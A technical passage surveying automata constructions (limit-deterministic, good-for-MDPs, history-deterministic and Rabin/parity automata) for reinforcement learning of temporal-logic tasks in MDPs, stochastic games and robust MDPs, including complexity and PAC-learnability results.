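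Hahn and colleagues tried these tests on automata that Spot produced from 1,000 random LTL formulas:

| Result | Automata |
|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi automaton available | 315 |
| Good for MDPs by the ordinary game | 103 |
| Good for MDPs by a weaker game | 12 |
| Neither game succeeded | 501 |
| No answer within ten minutes | 69 |

An automaton that fails the game-based test may still be good for MDPs. The 115 nondeterministic automata from Spot that passed had 15.2 states on average, compared with 46.4 for LDBAs from the library Owl. A few large cases account for the gap, since Spot's automaton was smaller for only about a quarter of these formulas.

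### Guesses that are easier to learn

A planner with a full model can find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting components, but a learner has to find it by trial and error. A premature jump can ruin an episode. Hahn and colleagues identify three properties that help: few choices at each step, few opportunities to guess too early, and chances to correct a wrong guess.

"Slim" automata limit the choices to at most two moves for each state and letter. A slim automaton tracks the sets S and S′ of the breakpoint construction from the start. Its second move discards the states that have not been reached through an accepting transition, so the automaton can make this guess only once some state has been reached that way.

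In one test model, a supply of 12 units of milk falls by one at each step. The task is satisfied if at least one of five conditions on the supply eventually holds forever, and only "the supply is empty" does. The paper's appendix joins the conditions with "and", but they cannot all hold together, so "and" must be a mistake for "or". The agent learned the task with the 275-state slim automaton but not with the 7-state LDBA. In the LDBA, a learner choosing at random between waiting and five possible jumps would wait for all 12 steps only about once in 2.2 billion (6¹²) attempts.

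In another model, the agent removes chocolates from five boxes of 12 and must eventually keep the total odd forever. The total alternates between even and odd until the agent empties a box and keeps choosing it. The agent learned reliably with a 4-state slim automaton, which allowed a jump only after two odd totals in a row, but not with a 3-state LDBA, which allowed a jump at any odd total.

Being able to correct a guess helps with tasks such as FG x ∨ FG y. In the usual LDBA, the agent bets once on x or y and cannot switch. One paper presents a hand-designed "forgiving" automaton that lets the agent bet on x, lose and bet again any number of times. It compares this automaton with an LDBA and a slim automaton on a cart-pole task, using a neural network as the policy. On most of the track, misleading labels alternated between x and y. One end was always labelled y, but it lay behind a barrier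 that the cart failed to cross a third of the time. The paper concludes from the learning curves, averaged over three runs, that the choice of automaton matters even when all the candidates express the same task.

### How hard the property is to recognise

*On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an exponential-time procedure for deciding whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs. It also proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = PSPACE. Deciding whether a Büchi automaton is history-deterministic takes only polynomial time.

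The hardness proof uses an automaton that must choose between two branches before it reads the second letter. The first branch allows any second letter but accepts only if a given finite automaton accepts infinitely many of the blocks that follow. The second allows any sequence of blocks but requires a particular second letter. If the finite automaton accepts every word, the first branch is always safe. If it rejects some word, there is a random process whose output is in the language with probability 3/4, while either choice succeeds with probability only 1/2. Checking that guessing never lowers the probability of success is therefore as hard as checking whether a finite automaton accepts every word.

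Finding the smallest good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton is also PSPACE-hard, and so is deciding whether two states are enough. But limited guessing can save exponentially many states. Schewe and colleagues present a family of good-for-MDPs automata with n + 2 states for which every equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. Unrestricted guessing can make automata exponentially smaller still.

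Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, call an automaton semantically deterministic if all the moves from a state on the same letter lead to states that accept the same language. They prove that every such Büchi automaton is good for MDPs. A wrong guess does no lasting harm because the same situations recur in an end component, so the agent can keep guessing until it guesses correctly, and can do so infinitely often. But these automata express only the languages of deterministic Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton that replaces co-Büchi conditions or extra Rabin pairs must therefore make some guesses that rule out words it could otherwise accept, as the jump to copy i does.

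### Learners that follow new instructions

Recent deep-learning systems use LDBAs to train one policy for many tasks. The aim is for the policy to carry out LTL instructions that did not occur in training, which is called "zero-shot" performance.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) contrasts this approach with LTL2Action, a 2021 system that gives a neural network the formula's syntax tree. That network has to learn what "always" and "until" mean. Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton first makes this unnecessary. The new system gives its policy the whole sequence of conditions it must satisfy to complete the task, and the paper reports that this improves generalisation and performance.

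In a later version, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), the system builds an LDBA from the instruction and extracts sequences of Boolean formulas for the automaton's current state. A network encodes these sequences, combines them with the state of the world and outputs an action. In the paper's example, F red ∨ FG green, the agent can either reach red once or jump to a part of the automaton that requires green forever. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) also trains on LDBAs, with at most one jump in each run.

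*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) takes the subgoals from a Büchi automaton and completes them one by one without planning further ahead. It reports substantially better generalisation to complex new tasks than existing methods. It argues that the difficulty comes mainly from the many combinations of facts that can hold in a state, rather than from the structure of the formula or its automaton. If that is right, a high Rabin index is rarely the reason an instruction is hard for these systems.

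The theorems about ζ and γ guarantee only that the best policy for the reward is the best policy for the task. A neural network trained on a sample of instructions may not find that policy, so its success on new instructions has to be tested in experiments.

### Streett tasks and a simulated challenger

The construction with k + 1 copies works because a Rabin condition requires only one pair to succeed, and the agent can choose which. Choosing one pair is not enough for a Streett condition, which requires every pair to succeed. The same difficulty arises in computing the lowest probability of satisfying a Rabin condition, for example to find out how badly a system could perform, because this means maximizing the probability of the complementary Streett condition.

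According to Hahn and colleagues, converting a deterministic Streett automaton with n states and k pairs into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can require n · 2^Θ(k) states, even if the guesses need not be safe. The 5,122 states for ten strong-fairness demands are an example of this growth. In their paper on alternating automata, they avoid it by adding a simulated challenger who also makes choices. For demands of the form GF aᵢ → GF bᵢ, the game works as follows:

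1. The agent starts in a copy of the Streett automaton with no accepting transitions. When it has reached a suitable end component, it declares this and moves to copy 0.
2. Whenever aᵢ occurs, the challenger may move the game to copy i, which challenges the agent to produce bᵢ.
3. When bᵢ occurs, the game returns to copy 0 unless the challenger makes a new challenge.

After the declaration, every transition is accepting except those that stay in the same copy i ≥ 1. The challenger therefore wins only if the agent never declares or never meets the last challenge. In a suitable end component, every aᵢ that recurs has a bᵢ that the agent can also make recur, so the agent meets every challenge with probability 1.

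This automaton has n(k + 2) states, or only 12 for a one-state Streett automaton with ten demands. The learner now has to solve a Büchi game instead of an MDP, but similar rewards work for such games.

The challenger does not exist in the real world, so the agent cannot use its moves to decide what to do next. Hahn and colleagues replace the challenger with a record of the order in which the b's last occurred. The agent uses this record to select one of the copies and takes the action it learned there. There can be up to k! orders for k demands, but the agent needs the record only when it carries out the policy, not while it learns. The paper proves that the construction is correct but does not test it in a learning experiment.

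## Adversarial environments, where the index returns

A limit-deterministic automaton can guess safely in an MDP because the transition probabilities do not depend on its guesses. An opponent, however, may choose its moves in response to those guesses. For example, a robot that shares a building with people may need a guarantee that holds whatever they do.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* models such problems as turn-based stochastic games. A game of this kind is an MDP whose states belong to two players. The controller chooses the action in its own states, and the environment chooses in the others. The controller tries to maximize the probability of completing the task, and the environment tries to minimize it. The value of the game is the highest probability that the controller can guarantee:

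value = sup over controller strategies σ of inf over environment strategies τ of Pr(task under σ and τ).

An MDP is the special case of a stochastic game in which the environment has no choices. When the environment does have choices, the product with a deterministic automaton still gives the correct value, because the automaton's state depends only on the letters it has read, not on who produced them.

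### Betting against an opponent

The task GF b ∨ FG d has Rabin index 2. Suppose that in each round the environment emits either d, or a blank followed by b, and the controller cannot influence the letters. If the environment chooses the blank and b infinitely often, then b recurs. Otherwise, it eventually emits only d. Every play therefore completes the task, so the value is 1.

Now suppose the controller uses the three-state limit-deterministic automaton for this task. Whether the controller waits or bets, the environment has an answer.

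| Controller's position | Environment emits | Why the run fails |
|---|---|---|
| waiting in copy 0 | d | copy 0 has no accepting transitions |
| copy 1, betting on b | d | b never occurs again |
| copy 2, betting on d | a blank, then b | copy 2 cannot read a blank |

The value of the product is therefore 0, although the true value is 1.

If a fair coin replaces the environment, b occurs infinitely often with probability 1, so the controller can jump to copy 1 immediately. This strategy also wins for any coin that produces the blank and b with fixed positive probabilities.

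Hiding the bet from the environment doesn't help, even if the controller bets at random. The environment can emit d until the controller has made nearly all the jumps to copy 2 that it would ever make while d continues, then emit a blank and b, which makes those jumps fail. Each repetition uses up more of the total probability, so for any δ > 0, the chance of a further jump to copy 2 eventually falls below δ. The environment then emits d forever, which makes every jump to copy 1 fail too, so the controller succeeds with probability less than δ.

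The environment plays a single fixed word, which it can choose in advance if it knows the controller's policy. If an MDP produced this word, the controller could choose a policy to suit it and succeed with probability 1, but in a game one policy has to work against every word.

The same failure can occur with tasks of index 1. For FG dock, an opponent who controls the robot's position can keep it at the dock until the automaton moves to a state from which it accepts only if the robot never leaves, and then move the robot away for one step. If the robot then stays at the dock forever, it satisfies the task, but the automaton's run is still rejecting.

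### Guessing from the past saves no pairs

History-deterministic automata can resolve nondeterministic choices safely even against an opponent. The property is defined by a game. In each round, the opponent names a letter and a player answers with a transition on that letter. The player wins if the run is accepting or the opponent's word is outside the language. The automaton is history-deterministic if the player has a winning strategy.

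*The 2-Token Theorem* (Lehtinen and Prakash, 2025) gives one automaton on which the player wins and another on which the opponent wins. The first is a co-Büchi automaton over the letters a, b and c that accepts the words in which b or c eventually stops appearing. The player bets on which of these two letters has stopped and can choose again after losing a bet. The player wins by alternating between the two bets, for the same reason as in the betting automaton for the two radio masts. The second automaton accepts every word over a and b. One of its states waits for a to recur and the other waits for b. The opponent wins by always naming the letter that the player's current state is not waiting for.

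The player in the co-Büchi example needs one bit of memory to know which bet comes next. If we add this bit to the states, the automaton becomes deterministic and keeps its co-Büchi condition.

This works for every history-deterministic automaton. Suppose one with k Rabin pairs recognises a language L.

1. The game has an ω-regular winning condition and takes place on a finite graph, provided that the graph also includes a deterministic automaton that checks whether the word is in L. Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that the winner of such a game has a winning strategy with finite memory.
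2. Build a new automaton whose states (q, m) consist of a state q of the old automaton and a memory value m. On each letter, it takes the transition that the strategy prescribes and updates m.
3. Put a new transition in Finᵢ or Infᵢ if the old transition it contains is in that set.

The new automaton is deterministic and has k pairs. It accepts only words in L, because each of its runs is also a run of the old automaton, and it accepts every word in L, because the strategy wins. So k is at least the Rabin index of L, and guesses that depend only on the past cannot reduce the number of pairs below the index.

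The argument also covers Büchi conditions and every range of parity numbers. A task without a deterministic Büchi automaton therefore has no history-deterministic Büchi automaton either. On any Büchi automaton for such a task, the opponent wins the game above. That game is an environment in which every play completes the task but the product has value 0. Each of the Büchi automata that replace extra pairs in MDPs therefore fails against some opponent.

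This kind of guessing can reduce the number of states an automaton needs. Some history-deterministic parity automata are exponentially smaller than any deterministic equivalent. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* gives a polynomial-time method for making history-deterministic Büchi automata deterministic, so for them the reduction is at most polynomial. For tasks that depend only on which letters recur, such as GF b ∨ FG d, Casares and colleagues prove that history-deterministic parity automata need as many states as deterministic ones.

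Designers who want to use these automata need a way to recognise them. The direct method is to solve the game in step 1, but this takes exponential time because it first makes the automaton deterministic. Bagnol and Kuperberg proposed an easier game in 2018. After each of the player's moves, the opponent moves two tokens through the same automaton on the same letter. The player's run has to be accepting only if the run of at least one token is, so nobody needs to check separately whether the word is in the language.

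Lehtinen and Prakash prove that the player wins this 2-token game exactly when the automaton is history-deterministic. The test takes polynomial time when the number of parity numbers is fixed. If that number is part of the input, the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. The opponent needs two tokens because some automata pass the one-token test without being history-deterministic.

### Rewards that hold against an opponent

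*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* assumes the learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor which transitions are possible. For a deterministic Rabin automaton with one pair, the paper extends the reward from two discount factors to three.

| Product state | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| in Inf | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| in Fin | 0 | γ_C |
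| any other | 0 | γ |

All three factors approach 1, but γ does so much faster than γ_B, and γ_B much faster than γ_C. With γ_C = 0.99, γ_B = 0.9999 and γ = 0.999999, a run that visits Inf every ten steps and never visits Fin is worth about 0.92. A run that alternates between Inf and Fin forever is worth about 0.01, because each visit to Fin discounts the future a hundred times as heavily as a visit to Inf.

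Discounting has the same effect as ending the run at random. A state in Inf ends it in success with probability 1 − γ_B, a state in Fin ends it in failure with probability 1 − γ_C, and any other state ends it in failure with the tiny probability 1 − γ. This amounts to a parity reward that assigns 1 to states in Fin, 2 to states in Inf and 3 to all others.

The method is exact for one pair because a single Rabin pair is also a parity condition, for which neither player needs memory beyond the product state. With several pairs, the environment may need memory. Suppose the environment switches off one of two radio masts at every step, and the controller's task is FG g0 ∨ FG g1. The environment wins by alternating between the masts. But in the product with the one-state, two-pair automaton, an environment with a fixed choice in each state always switches off the same mast, so the controller succeeds.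 In the product with the one-pair betting automaton, the environment can win with fixed choices by switching off whichever mast the automaton is betting on.

For k pairs, the paper builds a larger game from k copies of the product, one for each pair, and the controller must eventually stay in one copy. A strategy that works in this game also works in the original, so the larger game's value is a lower bound on the original game's value. This bound can be far below the true value. In the betting game, the true value is 1 but the bound is 0, because the environment can emit d while the controller is in the copy for b, and a blank and b while it is in the copy for d.

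The condition in the paper's two-pair example simplifies to visiting s₁ or s₂ infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, so one pair would have been enough for the exact method. Two pairs can express the same condition less directly if, for instance, one requires visiting s₁ infinitely often and s₂ only finitely often, while the other requires only visiting s₂ infinitely often. The paper also applies its learning method to two robot motion-planning problems on grids.

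### Parity rewards in games

A designer can avoid the lower bound by starting from a deterministic parity automaton. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, prove that the reward with powers of ε, already used for GF b ∨ FG d in the coin-toss world, also works against an opponent. (They let the highest recurring number decide, with odd numbers winning, which is the same condition with the order reversed.)

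In the betting game, b, a blank and d end the episode with probability ε, ε² and ε³ respectively, and only a blank ends it in failure. The controller no longer bets, so the only question is what the environment can do to its reward. The environment does best by always emitting a blank and b, and the controller then earns

ε(1 − ε²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε²)) = (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε − ε²).

For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.99, and it tends to the true value of 1 as ε shrinks.

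Each player has an optimal memoryless strategy, and there are only finitely many memoryless strategies. Therefore, as with ζ in MDPs, strategies that are optimal for the reward are optimal for the task once ε is below some threshold.

Hahn and colleagues tested the reward on 14 games with 6 to 99,241 states. They used minimax Q-learning, which estimates a state's value as the best action value for the player who moves there. In one group of games, a cop chases a robber on a small house-shaped graph. The cop can win if the robber must move every turn, but not if the robber may stay put. If each move succeeds only half the time, the cop wins with probability 1 in both versions. The learned strategies matched all of these results.

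A model checker then computed how well each learned controller does against the best opponent. In 12 games, the controller achieved the optimal value, up to rounding. It achieved 0.86 instead of 13/15 (about 0.867) in a cop-and-robber game with unreliable moves, and 0.94 instead of 1 in a game between two robots on a grid. The robot game needed ε = 0.003 and took 1,031 seconds, while no other game took more than 14. The tests give little evidence about tasks that need several pairs, because twelve of the games used only two parity numbers and only a mutual-exclusion protocol had a range that allows a Rabin index of 2.

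High powers of ε make learning slow, so for MDPs, Hahn and colleagues propose a faster method that uses only ε itself. A small device runs alongside the product and moves at random into a part that tests one even number. On an MDP with six parity numbers, learning took 14 seconds with this device and 58 with the powers of ε. On the chocolates task, it took 8 seconds with the device, 13 with the powers of ε, and 1,524 with a limit-deterministic automaton.

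The device fails against an opponent, and the counterexample is essentially the betting game. The opponent emits b and blanks until the device starts to test whether b recurs, then emits d forever. The task succeeds, but the device stays in the wrong part and the controller receives no reward. A random guess is therefore as vulnerable as a deliberate one if the opponent can see it.

*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents a construction that speeds up learning without guessing. It arranges copies of the game in levels, and each level takes more of the parity numbers, or colours, into account. Play stays at a low level, with few rewards and discount factors, as long as the colours used there are enough to judge the current strategies. If a further colour keeps occurring, play moves with probability 1 to the level that includes it. The construction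 grows only linearly with the number of colours. For small enough ε, a model-free learner converges to a controller that maximizes the worst-case probability of completing the task.

### What each pair costs in a game

Each additional Rabin pair requires only one more end-component search when planning in an MDP, but in a game the number of pairs can dominate the running time. Emerson and Jutla proved that deciding who wins a Rabin game is NP-complete, even when the game has no random moves.

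The problem is in NP because the player with the Rabin condition needs no memory (*Deciding regular games*, 2024), so a winning strategy can be a table with one move per state. To check it, we delete the player's other moves and look for a reachable loop that violates every pair. Such a loop satisfies a Streett condition, so a polynomial-time search can find it.

Finding the table is the hard part. For n states, m edges and k pairs, an algorithm by Piterman and Pnueli takes O(m · nᵏ⁺¹ · k · k!) time. *Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees* (2024) removes k from the exponent of n and leaves a factor of (k!)^(1+o(1)). The paper also shows that its technique cannot do significantly better, because the trees it relies on must be about that large.

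*Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games* (Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that a factor of this kind is close to unavoidable. No algorithm can run in time 2^(o(k log k)) · n^O(1) unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails, and k! is about 2^(k log k). The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The proof uses Permutation SAT, the problem of finding an ordering of k items that meets given constraints. The order of the pairs was also the hard part of computing the Rabin index.

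For the robot that cleans 20 rooms, the single joint demand has index 2, so k! is 2. The 20 separate demands have index 21, so k! is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

In *Rabin Games Revisited*, Di Stasio and Vardi (2026) return to an algorithm implicit in a proof that Rabin published in 1972. They call the number of pairs in a game its Rabin index, even if the language needs fewer. One version of their algorithm removes one pair at a time. If the player is winning, then for some pair, play can reach a point from which the player can win without visiting that pair's Fin set again. Otherwise, an opponent could force play to visit every Fin set infinitely often, and no pair would hold. The algorithm therefore forbids each Fin set in turn, solves the remaining game, turns the states from which the player wins into targets, and repeats.

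A naive recursion may solve the same subproblem many times. Di Stasio and Vardi show that storing results in the original version, which removes one state at a time, gives a running time of 2^O(n) times a polynomial. This replaces the factorial with an exponential in the number of states, which helps only when the game is small and has many pairs. *Deciding regular games* takes a similar approach, working through all 2ⁿ sets of states.

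Parity games are easier. Neither player needs memory, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. Algorithms known since 2017 solve it in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log k) for k parity numbers. In 2024, Casares and colleagues called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm a major open question.

Tools that design controllers usually convert Rabin automata to parity automata first. The lower bound still applies, because the conversion can multiply the number of states by k!, but converting helps when that growth does not occur in practice. Di Stasio and Vardi argue that direct Rabin solvers deserve more attention, but they have not yet tested theirs in experiments.

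Reducing the number of colours in a parity game before solving it can also help. Huth, Kuo and Piterman (2013), in *The Rabin index of parity games*, use "Rabin index" for a different quantity, the smallest maximum colour that recolouring the game can achieve without changing the winners or their winning strategies, whichever player owns each state. Only cycles that visit no state twice matter, because play always ends up in such a cycle when both players use memoryless strategies.

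Huth and colleagues' index can be much smaller than the index of a language on the same graph. For example, suppose a corridor numbered n + 1 is connected in both directions to rooms numbered 1 to n. As an automaton, this graph has an alternating chain of n loops if n is at least 1. As a game, only its simple cycles matter, and each goes from the corridor to one room and back, so we can renumber the even rooms 0 and the odd rooms and the corridor 1. But simple cycles are hard to search for, and deciding whether the game's index is at least k is NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 2, whereas Carton and Maceiras minimise the colours of a parity automaton in polynomial time. Huth and colleagues approximate their index in polynomial time by considering all cycles, and report good results in practice.

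### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

An opponent can also represent what the designer doesn't know about the environment. In a robust MDP, each state-action pair has a set of possible distributions over next states, and after the agent acts, the environment chooses the worst one for the agent. The planner of Wolff and colleagues already used such sets.

Whether guessing remains safe depends on whether the environment can rule out an outcome. Suppose that in each round of the betting game the blank and b occur with probability p, and d otherwise. If the environment may choose any p from 0.01 to 1, then b recurs with probability 1 whatever the environment does, and a bet on b wins. If it may choose any p from 0 to 1, it can set p to 0 after a bet on b and to 1 after a bet on d. This is the original betting game, so the agent needs a deterministic or history-deterministic automaton.

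Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, compute exact success probabilities for parity conditions when linear inequalities describe the sets. Several of them had earlier covered only success with probability 1 and with positive probability. The 2026 paper proves that both sides have optimal policies that need no memory or randomness. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given probability is in both NP and coNP. It is also at least as hard as solving stochastic parity games, and the paper describes finding a polynomial-time algorithm for those games as a long-standing open problem.

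The algorithm starts with any memoryless policy and improves it repeatedly. With the policy fixed, only the environment has choices. The algorithm finds the end components where the environment can make the task fail, and a linear program computes the highest probability with which the environment can reach them. The agent then switches to any action with a better worst-case value one step ahead.

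These one-step comparisons can get stuck. If an agent waits forever in a room where the task fails, the value is 0 everywhere, even if walking round a circuit would complete the task. When no single step improves the value, the algorithm searches states of equal value for a place where the agent could succeed with probability 1 if the environment kept it there.

One alternative is to convert the robust MDP into an ordinary stochastic game in which the environment chooses among the corners of each set, though there may be exponentially many corners. On randomly generated MDPs and an inventory problem, where the number of possible next states grows with the model, the conversion exceeded the 120-second limit at a few hundred states. The new algorithm handled inventory problems with about 1,200 states. On the Frozen Lake grid world, where each action has at most three outcomes, the conversion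 was about ten times faster than the new algorithm and scaled to more than 10,000 states.

The agent may also be unable to see the exact state. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust MDPs with partial observation are equivalent to stochastic games with partial observation. Each can be converted into the other, and the size of the result is linear in the size of the original. Known results for these games therefore also apply to the robust models. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 when the environment sees everything.

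| Condition | Agent sees the state | Agent sees only part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete |
| co-Büchi | quadratic time | undecidable |
| any ω-regular condition, given as parity | in NP and coNP | undecidable |

With full observation, the problem is difficult when there are many parity numbers. With partial observation, it is decidable for one of the Büchi and co-Büchi conditions and undecidable for the other, though each needs only a single Rabin pair.

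## Limits that extra pairs do not remove

Some requirements cannot be expressed by a Rabin automaton of any size. For some tasks with tiny automata, no fixed number of trials is enough to learn a good policy. Adding acceptance pairs removes neither limit, even for an agent that sees everything.

### Requirements beyond finite automata

Suppose the owner wants the robot to be at the dock at least half the time in the long run. Let d(t) be the number of the first t steps that the robot spends at the dock. For every number c smaller than 1/2, d(t)/t must eventually stay above c. This task is not ω-regular. To see why, suppose a deterministic automaton with n states accepts exactly the histories that fulfil it.

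1. Let the automaton read (dockⁿ awayⁿ)^ω. The fraction tends to 1/2, so the automaton accepts.
2. In each block of n "away" letters, the run passes through n + 1 states, counting the one where the block begins. It therefore visits some state twice and completes a cycle within the block.
3. In every block, insert a second copy of the letters of that cycle. The run now goes round the cycle twice and is otherwise unchanged, so it uses the same transitions infinitely often and still accepts.
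4. Each block now has n "dock" letters and at least n + 1 "away" letters. In the long run, the robot is at the dock at most n/(2n + 1) of the time, which is less than half, so the automaton accepts a history that fails.

The proof uses only the fact that acceptance depends on the loop in which the run ends, so it holds for any number of Rabin pairs and for Muller conditions.

A reward of 1 for each step at the dock does not express this task either, because it can favour a robot that never fulfils the task. A robot that is certain to spend 45% of its time at the dock never fulfils the task but has an average reward of 0.45. A robot that spends 60% of its time there with probability 1/2, and no time there otherwise, fulfils the task with probability 1/2 but has an average reward of 0.3.

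Extra pairs also do not let an automaton count without bound. Suppose the robot must never have dropped off more parcels than it has picked up. An automaton with n states must be in the same state after i pickups as after j pickups, for some i < j ≤ n. If the robot then drops off j parcels and waits forever, it meets the requirement after j pickups but violates it after i, yet the automaton accepts both runs or rejects both. Bounded counting requires more states but no more pairs. For example, if the robot can carry at most ten parcels, 12 states are enough: one for each load from zero to ten, and a trap.

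### Conditions on policies

So far every task has been a set of histories, and the agent has maximized the probability of producing one of them. An owner may instead want the robot to complete one task with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, maximize the probability of completing another. We cannot tell from a single history whether a policy meets the 0.9 threshold.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Dominik Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example that we can picture with a delivery robot. The robot can stay at the dock or take a road that leads to the customer with probability 1/2 and into a ditch with probability 1/2. It must avoid the ditch with probability at least 0.9.

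| Policy | Delivers | Avoids the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 1 |
| Leave at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin once: leave with probability 0.2, otherwise stay forever | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The third policy is the best that meets the threshold. If some set of histories expressed the owner's demand, the best policies would be exactly those most likely to produce a history in the set. If always staying produces one with probability x and leaving at once produces one with probability y, the third policy produces one with probability 0.8x + 0.2y. This average can equal the highest probability any policy achieves only if x and y both equal it. Leaving at once would then also be a best policy, although it puts the robot in the ditch half the time. So no set of histories, ω-regular or not, expresses the demand.

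The robot must also remember the result of its coin toss. If it tossed the coin again at every step, with the same positive probability of leaving each time, it would eventually leave with probability 1.

Dominik Wagner and colleagues study this kind of demand for two recurrence tasks, each requiring the agent to visit a set of states infinitely often. They prove that if any policy meets the threshold, some optimal policy makes a single random choice between two policies without memory. These two policies may need to randomize at every step, but they can be deterministic if they have one extra bit of memory that records which of the two sets the agent visited last.

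### Two buttons and an unknown probability

For reward-based learning, the usual finite-sample guarantee is that the learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

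Yang and colleagues show with a pair of small MDPs that this is impossible for F dock. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two buttons. Each press does nothing with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one button moves the robot to the dock and the other to a closet it can never leave. The left button leads to the dock in the first MDP, and the right button does in the second. In each MDP, the best policy always presses the correct button and succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

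In both worlds, the robot leaves the corridor with probability p at each step, whatever it does. If the last button a policy presses in the corridor is the left one with probability v, the policy succeeds with probability v in the first world and 1 − v in the second. So for ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best success probability in both worlds.

Suppose the learner samples N presses and nothing happens, which has probability at least (1 − p)^N. Its data are then equally likely in both worlds, so in at least one of them it picks a near-optimal policy with probability at most 1/2. In that world, its failure probability is at least (1 − p)^N/2. Keeping this below δ requires

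N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,609 presses if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p tends to zero, so no finite N works for every p. The bound also holds for a learner that can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

The difficulty comes from a jump in the best success probability, which is 0 if p = 0 and 1 for every positive p. It does not come from the Rabin index, since the automaton for F dock has two states and one pair. A deadline removes the jump. If the robot must reach the dock within 10,000 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability less than 0.01, so choosing the wrong button lowers that probability by less than 0.01.

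### The learnable tasks

Two groups proved general versions of this result in 2021. Alur, Bansal and colleagues show in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety tasks, and note that their proof can be adapted to reachability. Yang and colleagues show that the PAC-learnable LTL tasks are exactly the finitary ones, whose outcome is always known after a fixed number of steps.

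To prove this, Yang and colleagues build a pair of worlds like the two-button ones for every other LTL task. For GF dock, the robot starts at the dock and each press usually leaves it there, but with probability p, one button locks it in at the dock forever and the other locks it out forever. Its success depends only on which of these happens, however long it has been at the dock.

The general construction uses the fact that a task is finitary exactly when it is both a safety task and a guarantee task. If a task is not a guarantee task, some successful history repeats a block forever, but switching to a certain continuation after any number of repetitions would make it fail. If a task is not a safety task, some failing history repeats a block forever, but switching to a certain continuation after any number of repetitions would make it succeed. In both cases, the corridor produces the repeating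 block, one button makes the block repeat forever, and the other leads to the continuation.

A finitary task has Rabin index at most 1, so no LTL task of index 2 or more is learnable in this sense. But most familiar tasks of index 1, including F dock, G ¬stairwell, GF dock and FG dock, are not learnable either.

Yang and colleagues ran several existing learners, including the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, on the two-button problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the probability of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the sample grew. The learners needed more samples when p was smaller. A designer who doesn't know p cannot tell whether a given sample is large enough.

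### What a learner needs to know

Knowing more about the world can restore the guarantee. In the two-button worlds, knowing a lower bound on p is enough. If p is at least 0.001, 2,302 presses produce a move with probability at least 0.9, and one move shows which button is correct.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, instead give the learner a time horizon T. Their learner combines a deterministic Rabin automaton with its current model of the world, and counts a world state as known after enough visits. For T steps, it then follows a policy that is likely to reach either an accepting end component or an unknown state. The number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the MDP and the automaton.

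This method accepts any LTL task, although *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) describes it as limited to finite-horizon tasks. The horizon T limits the time a run may take to reach an accepting end component, after which the task may continue forever. T must still be long enough for a near-optimal policy to reach such a component, which takes on the order of 1/p steps in the two-button worlds.

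Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure how long a run takes to show its long-run behaviour. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually settles, with probability 1, in a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time of the policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some such set twice. The ε-recurrence time of the MDP is the largest ε-recurrence time of any policy with one fixed action per state.

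Given T, the algorithm works on the product as follows:

1. Treat every state-action pair that the learner has tried fewer than k times as certain success. For a Rabin condition, this imaginary success gets a pair of its own.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the resulting model and follow it for T steps in the real world.
3. Update the estimated probabilities and repeat until the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tried pair within T steps.

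The optimism in step 1 makes the learner explore, because untried actions look attractive. For S states and A actions, the algorithm uses

k = ⌈ln(2SA/δ) · S²T²/(2ε²)⌉

and returns a policy within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. It handles any number of Rabin pairs because it plans with the whole acceptance condition instead of learning from separate rewards for each pair.

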